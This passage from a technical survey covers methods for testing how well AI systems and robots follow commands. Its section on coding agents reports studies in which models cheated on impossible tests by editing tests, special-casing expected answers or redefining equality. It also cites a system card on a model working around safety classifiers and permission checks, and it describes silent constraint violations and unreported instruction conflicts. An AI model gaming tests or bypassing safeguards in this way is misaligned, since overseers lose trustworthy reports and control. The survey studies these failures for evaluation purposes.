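Suppose there are ten bins, with $p = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta_C = 0.05$, and the tester wants 90 percent confidence overall.

- The number of start states is $\ln(0.0025)/\ln(0.9) = 56.9$, which rounds up to 57.
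- The condition $0.95\,(1-\delta_R)^{57} \ge 0.90$ leaves an error of only $\delta_R = 0.00095$ for each start state.
- The number of runs per start state is $\ln(0.000095)/\ln(0.95) = 180.6$, which rounds up to 181.
- The total is 57 × 181, or 10,317 runs.

Allowing each start state an error of 0.05 would be a mistake. It would take only 104 runs per state, but the overall confidence would be $0.95^{58}$, or 5 percent. The first theorem usually requires more runs than necessary, though, because it has to hold for any model. When the researchers checked it on Gemma3-4B with a single start state, about 40 runs were enough, while the formula required 104.

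The formality experiments gave three small language models up to five turns to write text with a requested formality score, as rated by a learned scorer. After each miss, a program told the model the requested score and the score of its last text, which often led to overshoot. Without worked examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach the whole range within five turns, and all leaned toward formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Qwen3-4B's median error was 0.09. The researchers had checked by hand that suitable texts exist for the requested scores, so SmolLM3-3B's misses were not due to impossible requests. Larger versions of Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters, reached more of the range.

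The object-count test described earlier used an automatic object detector as the readout, and the results depended heavily on which of 80 kinds of object the researchers requested. All images also began from the same blank start state, so the experiment provides little evidence about control from different starting points. The threshold $p = 0.05$ is also slightly too high here, because the theorem does not cover values as rare as these counts. With 21 equally likely requests, from 0 to 20 objects, a perfect generator would produce each count in only 4.8 percent of images.

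Image saturation, or how vivid the colors are, is the clearest example of why reachability isn't enough. Two generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the full range of saturation levels, but the level they produced had almost no correlation with the level requested (below 0.1). Conversely, SmolLM3-3B was usually right when asked for an odd or an even number, but it failed the controllability test because it was unreliable from some start states.

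The guarantee holds only for the inputs, readout and start states that the tester chose. A value unreachable with one prompt template may be easy to reach with another. The method also doesn't measure anything inside the model, so it can't show why a failure occurred.

The second theorem limits only the mistake of including a value that doesn't belong. Cheng and colleagues state that the estimate never leaves out a value that does belong. Apart from sampling error, that is true if a value must be reachable from every start state to belong, but not under the 90 percent definition. A value reachable from 95 percent of start states belongs in the set under that definition, yet it has only a 5 percent chance of remaining after 57 intersections ($0.95^{57}$). A value's absence from the estimate is therefore weak evidence that users can't get it.

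A smaller problem is that the estimated set may include values that are rarer than the threshold. A value that the model produces in 2 percent of runs is below the threshold and counts as unreachable, but it has a 97 percent chance of appearing at least once in 181 runs. The proof doesn't allow for these extra values.

### What a system does with an impossible command

No system can meet a target that is beyond what is possible, so the size of the error matters less than how the system behaves. A tester can sort the results into four types.

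- The system stays at the nearest possible value. An agent scores 100 on the command "120" when 100 is the maximum.
- Its behavior collapses. The same agent scores 10.
- It silently breaks the limit. A robot finishes its route with three collisions on a budget of one and reports nothing.
- It says that it can't meet the command.

Collapse can begin at targets well within what is possible. When Cheng and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for sentences with a high average word length, it tended to return stock phrases such as "A cat sat on a mat", whose words average about two letters, even though sentences with much longer words exist.

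When a target is out of reach, the operator usually wants the nearest possible value, preferably with a warning. If someone asks for a score of 120 and the maximum is 100, an agent that scores 100 has done as well as it could. With a budget, the nearest possible value is still a violation. If a robot can't complete its route with fewer than 1.5 collisions on average and the budget is 1, it should report the problem before setting off. Some systems, such as a drone in mid-flight, can't safely stop, and for those it is better to exceed the budget as little as possible and raise an alarm. Designers have to decide in advance which response a system should use. In Brahmanage and Kumar's method, the agent may choose only actions that would let it stay within the remaining budget in expectation, and its policy is undefined when no such action exists.

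Often a system can meet its budget, but not while also completing the task. A robot can avoid all collisions by standing still, but then it delivers no parcels. If it gives up the task to stay within the budget, it should at least report that.

A yes-or-no score loses most of these distinctions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which tests models that take images as well as text, gives 1 point to a response that notes that a task isn't feasible and refuses or proposes a workaround, and 0 to one that overlooks the problem. This score sensibly measures honesty about limits, but it gives a near miss without a warning the same 0 as a complete failure. It is better to record what the model did separately from whether it gave a warning.

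Language models often don't warn the user when instructions conflict. For *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 detailed instructions and added one to six contradictory requirements to each, such as "exactly five sentences" and "at least 10 sentences" for the same email. They sorted 3,600 responses from six models by how each response handled the conflict. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning any problem 97.5 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it mentioned the conflict in only 45 percent of cases. It asked the user what to do in 36 percent of cases, and chose a solution and said so in the other 9 percent.

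The models could usually detect the conflicts they failed to mention. In a separate test, the researchers asked models directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, and GPT-4o was usually right. Qwen2.5-32B found nearly every case with more than two conflicts, yet it rarely mentioned them when writing. Repeated sampling can expose the same gap between ability and behavior in an agent.

Telling the models to look for conflicts helped, but it also caused false alarms. With this prompt, GPT-4o asked for clarification in 96 percent of the cases with one conflict and in 40 percent of the cases with none. Across the four models tested this way, the false alarm rate ranged from 22 to 53 percent. A test with only impossible requests would have missed the false alarms, so every such test needs to include possible requests too. These models are old, and newer ones may catch more conflicts and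 raise fewer false alarms.

### Recording which of two commands gives way

Testers also want to know which command a system follows when two conflict, and the conflict has to be clear. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives "Respond in English" and "Respond in French" as a good pair. Its annotators had to revise pairs like "150–200 words" and "brief", since a 150-word email might count as brief.

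The tester should first give each command alone, because a command that the system never follows will appear to have lower priority than any command it is paired with. The tester should then give both commands together, in both orders. He et al. found that the later of two conflicting requirements was more likely to be followed, so a tester who uses only one order may think a command has priority when it merely came last.

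For each response, the tester records whether it satisfied only command A, only command B, or neither. If a response seems to satisfy both, either the readout is faulty or the commands didn't really conflict. Priority is measured as the percentage of responses that satisfied A, out of those that satisfied exactly one command. The percentage that satisfied neither needs to be reported separately.

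Vasileva ran the most systematic test of this kind, using 444 provably impossible prompts and checking each rule with a fixed program instead of a model judge. As expected, no response satisfied every rule in its prompt. The table shows how often responses followed each rule in five direct conflicts.

| Rule that survived more often | Survived | Conflicting rule | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 73–100% | Avoid a letter that they contain | 0–7% |
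| Use no digits | 84–91% | Include digits | 0–4% |
| Alternate long and short sentences | 56% | Make sentence lengths steadily rise or fall | 7% |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 62% | Never repeat a word | 2% |
| Put six animals in order | 33% | Avoid the letter "r", which is in all six names | 7% |

Models very consistently included required words at the expense of avoiding a forbidden letter, even when the prompt contained two to six other rules. With those added rules, responses included the required words in 82 to 89 percent of cases and followed the letter rule in at most 4 percent. In the animal puzzle, by contrast, about 60 percent of responses satisfied neither rule, so it would be misleading to say that the models prioritized the puzzle.

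Vasileva suggests that when models have to choose between two rules, they follow the one that takes more planning. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two of the conflicts, with three prompts each. But in the other 389 prompts, which contained many rules that could not all be followed at once, models followed easy rules, such as avoiding a particular word, in 90 to 100 percent of cases, and rules that require exact counting throughout the text in 7 percent at most. However, models often break the counting rules even when all the rules in a prompt can be followed, so the difference may have little to do with which rules they prioritize.

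### Coding agents and tests that no honest program can pass

An agent can break an instruction without saying so and still appear to succeed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the automatic tests so that they contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different answers to the same question. The agent is told that the specification takes priority and that it must not modify the tests. It can therefore pass only by breaking an instruction, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats.

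The harder set of tasks came from SWE-bench, which consists of real repairs to large software projects. The researchers ran the official solution and an empty one on each task, and removed any task where either passed. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On short programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, it cheated on only 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks.

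Some agents cheated by editing the tests. Others wrote code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer, counted how often the test had called it so that it could answer differently the second time, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. Making the tests read-only stopped the editing but not the other methods.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on cheating in the puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the conflicting puzzles under a loose prompt, but on only 1 percent under a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. On the larger software tasks, a similar change lowered the rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

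Part of that remaining 54 percent may come from the test's design. The agent had to keep submitting for a fixed number of turns and got an error message after each failure, so explaining the flaw didn't end the task. When the researchers let agents stop by flagging the problem for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and OpenAI o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. A tester should therefore give the system a practical way to report that a command is impossible, and compare the results with and without it.

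Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking* summarizes Anthropic's tests of its own models, each run with and without a prompt discouraging cheating.

| Model and impossible task | Cheating rate | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |

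The newer Mythos Preview cheated less in every comparison. For Opus 4.6, the prompt seems to have increased cheating on computer-use tasks, although a difference of that size could be chance if the test had few tasks. More recently, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses Anthropic monitored during internal use, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to complete the user's request.

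An agent that can't solve the ordinary version of a task may also be unable to cheat on the impossible version, so a low cheating rate can reflect low ability. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* reports that GPT-5-mini cheated consistently once a task became impossible, while Llama 4 Maverick rarely did. In the chip-design test described earlier, Llama 4 Maverick met none of its objectives and seemed to give up early. Zhong and colleagues therefore plot each model's cheating rate next to its success rate on the original tasks.

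## Commands that change during a run

In most of the tests so far, the command stayed the same for the whole run. But an operator with a joystick changes a walking robot's speed every few seconds, and a user may correct a language model several times in one conversation. A robot that always eventually reaches the commanded speed can still be dangerous if it takes two seconds to obey "stop".

Control engineers test for this with a few standard signals. A *step* changes the command suddenly and then holds it, which shows how quickly and smoothly the system responds. A *ramp* raises the command steadily, which shows how far the system lags behind and where it reaches its limit. In a *disturbance* test, the command stays fixed and the tester pushes the system away from it, for example by shoving a robot.

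Suppose a robot is standing still when its operator commands 1.0 meters per second (m/s), and a tester reads its speed every half second.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tracking error | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

- *Rise time* is how long the system takes to first get near its final value, usually to 90 percent of it. The final speed is 0.9, and the first reading above 0.81 comes at 1.0 seconds.
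- *Overshoot* is how far the system goes past the command, here 0.2 m/s. (Many engineers measure it from the final value instead, which gives 0.3.)
- *Settling time* is how long the error takes to enter a chosen band and stay there. For a band of ±0.15 m/s it is 2.0 seconds. The speed is also inside the band at 1.0 seconds, but it leaves again.
- *Steady-state error* is the error that remains once the system has stopped changing, here −0.1 m/s.
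- *Accumulated error* adds up the size of the error over time. The eight sizes sum to 2.0 and each covers half a second, so the result is 1.0 meter.

Each of these measures can mislead on its own. A robot that responded to the same command by settling at 0.2 m/s within a tenth of a second would have an excellent rise time. Accumulated error grows as long as a steady-state error remains, here by 0.1 meters every second, so it is comparable only between tests of the same length. With a band of ±0.05 m/s, the robot in the table never settles, so it has no settling time.

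Some of the error after a sudden change in the command is unavoidable. A robot that can accelerate at no more than 5 m/s² needs at least 0.6 seconds to go from rest to 3 m/s, so it falls at least 0.9 meters behind a robot that obeyed instantly. For this reason, *S-Cheetah* (2026) limited how fast the commands to its four-legged robot could change during training. A tester can limit the test commands in the same way, or subtract the unavoidable part from the measured error.

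### Velocity commands for walking robots

Walking robots are the best-studied case, because their commands are physical quantities and a motion-capture system can measure the result. In *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a controller for the Mini Cheetah, a 9-kilogram four-legged robot, and tested it in simulation on combined commands for forward speed (−6 to 6 m/s) and turning rate (−6 to 6 radians per second). They divided these ranges into cells of 0.5 by 0.5, ran five trials in each cell, and mapped the root-mean-square tracking error.

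Speed and turning rate need to be tested in combination because the fastest turn a robot can make depends on its speed. Turning requires a sideways acceleration equal to the speed times the turning rate, and friction limits that acceleration. If the limit is 9.8 m/s², a robot running at 3 m/s can turn at up to about 3.3 rad/s, but one running at 5 m/s can turn at only about 2 rad/s. The region of low error on the map had roughly this shape, which suggests that the robot had reached a physical limit. A tester who varied speed only on straight runs and turning rate only on the spot would have missed this limit.

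To compare controllers, Margolis and colleagues calculated the *command area*, the area of the map where the two errors add up to less than a threshold $\epsilon_0$:

$$\epsilon[v] + \epsilon[\omega] < \epsilon_0$$

Here $\epsilon[v]$ is the error in forward speed and $\epsilon[\omega]$ is the error in turning rate. The sum treats an error of 0.1 m/s as equal to one of 0.1 rad/s, which is a choice. The score also needs the usual baseline, a robot that never moves, which has a command area of about $2\epsilon_0^2$. That is only 0.18 at a threshold of 0.3, but it grows quickly as the threshold loosens. A controller that practiced on the full range of commands from the start learned only to jitter in place, so its error was equal to the command and its map still looked good near the center, where commands are small.

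Training for the successful controllers began with slow commands and added faster ones as the robot earned enough reward on similar commands. The better of two such schemes tracked combinations of speed and turning rate, so it could avoid devoting most of the practice to combinations that no robot could follow.

At high speed, tracking in simulation poorly predicted tracking on the real robot. When the researchers ramped the command up to 6.0 m/s, their controller reached 5.46 m/s in simulation and 3.81 m/s in reality. A version that could not adapt to the ground and the robot's own properties looked almost as good in simulation, at 5.07 m/s, but reached only 2.49 m/s in reality. In *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2023), a simulated humanoid kept walking when the command ramped past 1 m/s, but its tracking errors grew.

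The 2022 map has one error per combination of commands, so it can't distinguish a robot that responds slowly from one that settles at the wrong speed. *HuMBLE* (2026) distinguishes them by mapping both the tracking error and the rise time. Its testers suddenly changed a humanoid robot's command to each of a wide range of values and compared the results with those of a controller trained only to follow velocity commands and stay upright. They took the speed 3.0 seconds after each change as the final value, which is practical but would be misleading if the robot was still speeding up or swaying at that point.

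Other recent tests report less detail. After large jumps in the commanded turning rate, a simulated four-legged robot in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) took about 0.5 seconds to come within 0.2 rad/s of the new rate. This is a settling time only if the robot then stayed within that range.

Some testers use a smooth wave as the command instead of a step. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) did this in ten trials on a real humanoid, with a wave that repeated every 4 seconds and peaked at 0.75 m/s, and *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) used a wave to compare a learned controller with the manufacturer's. The error depends heavily on how quickly the wave repeats. A robot that copied the 4-second wave perfectly but 0.2 seconds late would have an error of up to 0.23 m/s, compared with only 0.02 m/s for a 40-second wave.

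For disturbances, the main measures are how often the robot recovers and how long it takes. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) describes 1,024 simulated runs of 30 seconds in which a humanoid was jolted every 5 seconds, equivalent to a sudden change in velocity of 5 m/s forward or backward or 3 m/s sideways. The robot recovered from about 98 percent of the resulting falls, took 1.5 seconds on average to stand up again, and went back to following its command. Even at that rate, about 10 percent of runs would include a failed recovery if each run contained five falls and the recoveries were independent.

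### Corrections over several turns

When a user tells a language model that its text was too formal and asks for another, the conversation works like a feedback loop. A simple model of the loop is

$$e_{t+1} = (1-g)\,e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the tracking error at turn $t$ and $g$ is the strength of the correction. With $g = 1$ the next text is exactly right, and with $g = 0.5$ the error halves each time. With $g = 1.5$ the model overshoots but still converges, so an error of +0.3 becomes −0.15 and then +0.075. At $g = 2$ it swings between +0.3 and −0.3 forever, and above 2 the swings grow.

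The results of Cheng and colleagues' formality experiments looked more like the overshooting cases, even though the feedback showed the model how far it had missed. The overshoot was most visible when Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B also had five worked examples in the prompt. These two models could reach more of the formality range in a single turn with examples than in five turns of feedback without them. SmolLM3-3B could reach more of the range with five turns of feedback and no examples.

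Their dialogues continued until the model reached the requested score. That suits a study of which scores a model can reach, but a system that oscillates around the target also passes through it. To measure settling time, the tester has to keep asking for new versions after the model first reaches the target and check that the error stays small.

### Instructions that fade

A command can also lose its effect without anyone changing it. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) had two language models talk to each other, one as the user and one as the assistant, each with its own standing instructions. After eight rounds, the researchers tested whether the assistant still followed its instructions. In one example, GPT-3.5 followed them at first but no longer did when asked the same question again after a long conversation.

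That model is now very old, so the example provides little evidence of how quickly today's models stop following instructions. The method is still useful, especially if the tester asks the question at several points, not only at the end. Each question should go to a separate copy of the conversation, because an answer that follows the instruction may remind the model of it. A second conversation of the same length, with the instruction repeated just before the question, would show whether the model had lost track of the instruction or could no longer do the task.

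### Holding a quantity within bounds

Thermostats mostly keep one quantity near a fixed value while the surroundings change it, which is simpler than following a changing command. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can do this. At each of 100 steps, the model saw the current value and chose how much to add to it. The value then changed by a random amount between −5 and +3. The model received a small reward for whatever it added, but it received a penalty of ten times the deviation whenever the value was more than 10 from the target.

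The model couldn't subtract, so it could only add nothing and wait when the value was too high. The random change averaged −1 per step, so waiting worked, but slowly. A program that added to the value when it was low and otherwise did nothing would do well.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini mostly held a single quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, both models sometimes let one grow far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps. It then began adding to the second at nearly every step, even though it was already too high, and finished 227 above the target. In another run, GPT-4o mini added 15, then 20, then 25, and by step 99 it was adding 325 at a time. The second quantity was then 10,984 above its target, so the model earned 325 points for that addition and lost 109,840 for the excess.

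The first of these runs would have passed a 40-step test. Good scores for this kind of task are the share of steps within bounds, the step at which the quantity leaves them permanently, and the largest deviation. An average over the whole run is less useful because one runaway dominates it.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models copied their own earlier actions, which remained visible in the conversation. In a related task about harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini began taking 2, 3 and 4 units in turn and was still doing so at step 100, although the resource had reached its maximum and there was no reason to vary the amount. They also suggest that models may fall back on maximizing when they are unsure. The task doesn't require a record of past actions, so a tester could help separate the two explanations by giving the model the same current values with and without that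 record. If the runaway stops when the record is removed, copying is the better explanation.

The study ran each model only ten times per task and doesn't report how often the failures occurred. Both models are also several generations old. The study is good evidence that a model can control a quantity for dozens of steps and then lose control of it, but it doesn't show how often current models do this.

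### Feedback controllers inside the model

Ordinary steering adds a vector to a model's activations at a fixed strength, whatever happens next. Engineers call this *open-loop* control. A *closed-loop* controller measures the result and adjusts. The most common kind is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$u_k = K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})$$

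Here $u_k$ is the push at step $k$, the $K$ values set the strength of each term, and $e_k$ is the target minus the measured value, which is the tracking error with its sign reversed.

The proportional term alone leaves a steady-state error. Suppose something pulls the measured value down by 1 at every step and $K_P$ is 0.5. The proportional term balances that pull only when the error $e$ satisfies $0.5\,e = 1$, so the value settles 2 below the target. The integral term keeps growing until that gap closes, but by then it is large enough to carry the value past the target. The derivative term reduces this overshoot by responding to how fast the error is changing.

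Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, found the same pattern inside neural networks. They treated each layer as a time step and traced the average gap between the actual and desired activations. With the proportional term alone, the gap settled at a nonzero value. Adding the integral term eliminated the remaining gap after a large overshoot, and the full controller overshot much less.

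Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that this method computes its pushes in advance, so it is in effect open-loop when the model runs. Their controller measures how strongly a feature is present at each layer, compares that with a set target, and sizes the push accordingly. They derive an upper bound on the error, and in ten runs on Gemma-2-2B the measured error stayed below it at every layer. The bound relies on constants estimated from sampled runs, so it is not guaranteed to hold for new prompts.

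A model can hit a target for an internal feature and still miss one for the text. Skifstad and colleagues had models continue the words "Once upon a time" 500 times per concept and counted how many of the stories a model judge found relevant to the concept. A higher setting generally produced more relevant stories, but the response curve differed between concepts. An operator who wants a concept to appear in half of the stories would have to measure that concept's response curve first.

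On Llama-3.2-1B, their controller and a PID controller with the same kind of target both cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.4 to 0.04 percent. But perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model, rose from 8.9 to 11.9 with their controller and to 192 with the PID controller. Text with a perplexity that high is probably close to gibberish. A tester who scored only toxicity would have rated the two controllers equally.

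In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) tried PID control on a model that moves a robot arm. The target speed was 30 centimeters per second. Across four groups of tasks, the arm averaged 11.3 to 17.5 centimeters per second without the controller and 10.9 to 17.6 with it. The researchers point out that these averages include periods when the arm has to stand still to grasp something, but their measure of speed during fast movement barely changed either.

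They describe the result as stable regulation with little loss of task success. The success rate was 72.5 percent with the controller and 71.4 percent without it, while a strong fixed push cut it to about 2 percent. But the controller seems to have preserved success on these tasks mainly by not changing the speed. On a second collection of tasks, it raised the average speed from 16.9 to 18.9, still far short of 30.

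### Where the comparison with control engineering strains

Settling times for robots are measured in seconds, so they can be compared across robots. Text has no equivalent unit, and the studies above count time in conversation turns, decisions or network layers. A model that settles in three turns may have written 30 words or 3,000, so testers should report the amount of text along with the number of turns.

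Accumulated error is also often uninformative. If a user throws away the first two drafts and keeps the third, only the third draft's error matters, apart from the time lost. The sum over all steps is informative in a task like *BioBlue* because every step has consequences.

A language model's input grows with every turn, so a response measured at turn 2 may not hold at turn 20. This may violate another common assumption in control engineering, that a system responds the same way early and late in a run, as a robot roughly does until its battery runs low. The only remedy is to repeat the step test at several points in the conversation.

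Randomness can look like overshoot. If a model ignores all feedback and its attempts scatter evenly around the target, five attempts will include at least one on each side of the target 94 percent of the time, so nearly every trace will seem to oscillate. The model will also seem to correct itself, because the attempt after an unusually bad one is usually better. On average, its results would match $g = 1$, the perfect correction. To rule this out, the tester can average many conversations that start with the same miss and compare them with conversations in which the model tries again without feedback. Cheng and colleagues saw the same broad trends with and without random word sampling, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the overshoot they found.

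If each readout has a random error of 0.05, the difference between two readouts has a random error of about 0.07, so a derivative term reacts to changes that never happened. If the same scorer provides the feedback and grades the result, the model may also learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The recorded error can then shrink to zero while the text is still too formal for a human reader. A second scorer not used for feedback, or a sample of human ratings, would reveal the discrepancy.

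## Agents told what score to reach

Agents told what return to reach are easy to test because the environment already computes the score. In the original tests of Chen and colleagues' Decision Transformer, a simulated runner called HalfCheetah matched the requested returns almost perfectly. Later tests found much weaker obedience, with HalfCheetah among the worst cases.

### Seven targets on twelve datasets

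Tanaka and colleagues tested agents on four simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using three sets of recorded episodes for each robot. The episodes in the "medium" sets come from one half-trained agent, so most have similar returns. The "medium-replay" sets contain episodes from an agent's training up to that level, and the "medium-expert" sets combine the medium episodes with episodes from an expert.

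Each set had its own seven evenly spaced targets, chosen as described earlier. For each method, the researchers trained three agents with different seeds and ran each for 100 episodes per target. They rescaled the returns so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest was 100. Each cell in the table shows the mean absolute error of the Decision Transformer, followed by that of the researchers' redesign, the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT).

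| Robot | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.2 / 3.5 | 22.0 / 9.2 | 37.3 / 26.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 7.2 / 1.8 | 17.0 / 10.6 | 36.9 / 36.3 |
| Hopper | 12.2 / 4.4 | 12.9 / 4.8 | 16.3 / 6.5 |
| Walker2d | 8.1 / 4.0 | 17.2 / 11.0 | 23.6 / 10.8 |

The imaginary agent from earlier that always scores 50 has an error of 28.6. The Decision Transformer's error averages 19.5 over the twelve datasets and RADT's averages 10.8, which correspond to skill scores of 0.32 and 0.62. Both therefore respond to the target overall, but RADT follows it much more closely.

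Three results in the table are nevertheless worse than 28.6. Including the study's two other designs, 8 of 48 results are worse, all on medium data. An agent that ignores its target can easily do worse than 28.6 if its usual score is far from the middle. One that always scored 80 would have an error of 36.7, about the same as both systems on HalfCheetah's medium data. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the poor results to the extremely lopsided returns in the Ant and HalfCheetah medium data.

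They also describe some agents, including the Decision Transformer on Ant's medium-replay data, as scoring the same whatever the target. That can't be quite right for this agent. It must have responded a little, because its error was 23.2 and a constant score would give an error of at least 28.6.

On four Atari games, with only ten episodes per target, RADT again had smaller errors than the Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer's error on Qbert was 184. An agent that scores within the range of the targets can be off by at most 100, so this one must often have scored far outside that range. The three training runs differed so much (the standard error was 137) that one or two of them may account for most of the error.

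### Why the target has so little effect

Tanaka and colleagues trace the problem to attention, the step in which a transformer combines its inputs as a weighted average. The weights sum to 1, so more weight on the states and actions leaves less for the desired return. In the Decision Transformer mentioned earlier, which overshot every target, the states got most of the weight. The robot kept collecting reward at nearly the same rate after reaching its target.

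RADT keeps the desired returns from competing with states and actions for the model's attention. The first component it adds takes a weighted average of the desired returns alone. The second rescales the features of each state and action using the desired return at the same step. On Ant's medium-replay data, the full design had 15 percent of the Decision Transformer's error. Removing the first component raised this to 19 percent, and removing the second raised it to 42 percent.

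Attention can't be the whole explanation, though, since RADT was no better than the Decision Transformer on HalfCheetah's medium data. A newer study also suggests that the standard design can follow targets fairly well if the training requires it.

### A retest with more targets

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, retrained both systems from their official code and tested them on nine datasets, leaving out Ant. They set targets 100 return points apart, which gave at least 32 targets for Hopper and more than 120 for HalfCheetah. They averaged the returns from 30 episodes per target, then computed the root-mean-square error between these averages and the targets, so variation between episodes has little effect on the result. An agent that always scored 50 would have an error of about 29.

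RADT's advantage was much smaller in this test, with an average error of 18.6 against 21.4 for the Decision Transformer. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, RADT's error was 50.2 and the Decision Transformer's was 30.9. In Tanaka and colleagues' own test on that data, RADT's error was only 1.8.

The different targets probably explain much of the contrast. Tanaka and colleagues kept their targets within the range of returns in each dataset. Yang and Zhang used the same range of targets for all of a robot's datasets, so many targets were probably higher than any return in the medium and medium-replay data. An agent that scored about 9 regardless of the target would have an error of 50. RADT may therefore have scored far below the best score it had learned when given high targets. Together, the studies suggest that RADT follows targets closely when they are within the range of its data and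 poorly when they are outside it.

The highest-scoring agents were among the worst at hitting their targets. QT and QCS, which train the agent to prefer actions with a high estimated value, had the best maximum scores of the older methods. But their average errors were 34.2 and 32.8, which are worse than ignoring the target and always scoring 50. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, QT's error was 63.7, while an agent that always scored 100 would have an error of about 58. QT's agent seems to have performed close to its best almost regardless of the target.

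Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-Align DT, had an average error of 9.0. During training, it compares the agent's actions under two targets in the same situation. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the return from each action. The agent gets a penalty only if the higher target produces the action with the lower estimate, and the penalty equals the difference between the two estimates.

The researchers also tried this training on the standard Decision Transformer, without the layer they had added. The average error was 12.8, compared with 21.4 under ordinary training. The model's weak response to the target therefore seems to result more from ordinary training than from a limit of the design.

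A return target doesn't specify how the agent should reach it. In HalfCheetah, the agent earns reward mainly for forward speed, and Q-Align DT ran more slowly when the target was lower, which is probably what an operator would want. But when the researchers stopped updating the critic during the agent's training, agents with low targets often fell over in the first few steps and scored close to zero. Anyone testing a robot should record its speed and falls along with the return.

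### Skill and luck

Simulated robots of this kind are nearly deterministic, so the same action in the same state almost always has the same result. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that return targets can fail badly when results depend on chance, and that standard benchmarks do not reveal this.

Take a choice between two actions. The sure action always pays 1 point. The gamble pays 1 point with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 10. The training data contains 1,000 episodes, half with each action. All 500 sure episodes earned 1 point, and so did about 50 of the gambles. Of the 550 episodes with a return of 1, one in eleven therefore began with the gamble, and an agent told to get 1 point will gamble one time in eleven. Its average return is

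$$\frac{10}{11}\times 1 + \frac{1}{11}\times\big(0.1\times 1 - 0.9\times 10\big) = 0.1$$

The agent averages 0.1 points even though it could have guaranteed itself 1. More data wouldn't help, because one in eleven successful episodes would still be a gamble. The problem also wouldn't show up in the hit rate, since the agent gets exactly 1 point in 92 percent of its runs.

In Paster and colleagues' example, the agent can take a sure payment of 1 or one of two even-odds gambles. The smaller gamble pays 1 or loses 6, and the larger pays 5 or loses 15. An agent trained on random choices averages −0.17 when told to get 1. When told to get 5, the highest possible result, it always takes the larger gamble and averages −5. It does the same when told to get −15, the lowest possible result.

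The researchers proved when a return $z$ that occurs in the data is reliably achievable by this kind of training, assuming unlimited data and a network that learns it perfectly. At every step, the next state $s_t$ must satisfy

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1},\ \text{return} = z)$$

The left side is the probability of that state after the given states and actions. The right side is its probability among episodes that ended with return $z$. The two are equal if luck played no part in reaching the return. The gamble in the two-action example fails this condition, because it succeeds 10 percent of the time overall but 100 percent of the time in episodes with a return of 1.

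Their remedy, ESPER, makes the number in the command refer to an average return instead of a single episode's return. It sorts the recorded episodes into groups so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict what the environment will do next. It then replaces each episode's return with its group's average and trains the agent on those averages. In the two-action example, the sure episodes form a group that averages 1 and the gambles form one that averages −8.9, so an agent told to get 1 always takes the sure action.

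The researchers tested ESPER on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which the agent earns 1 point for a win and nothing otherwise. Ordinary return conditioning won at most 57 percent of games, and using twenty times as much data did not improve that rate. ESPER won up to 81 percent, and changing its target moved its win rate between about 30 and 80 percent.

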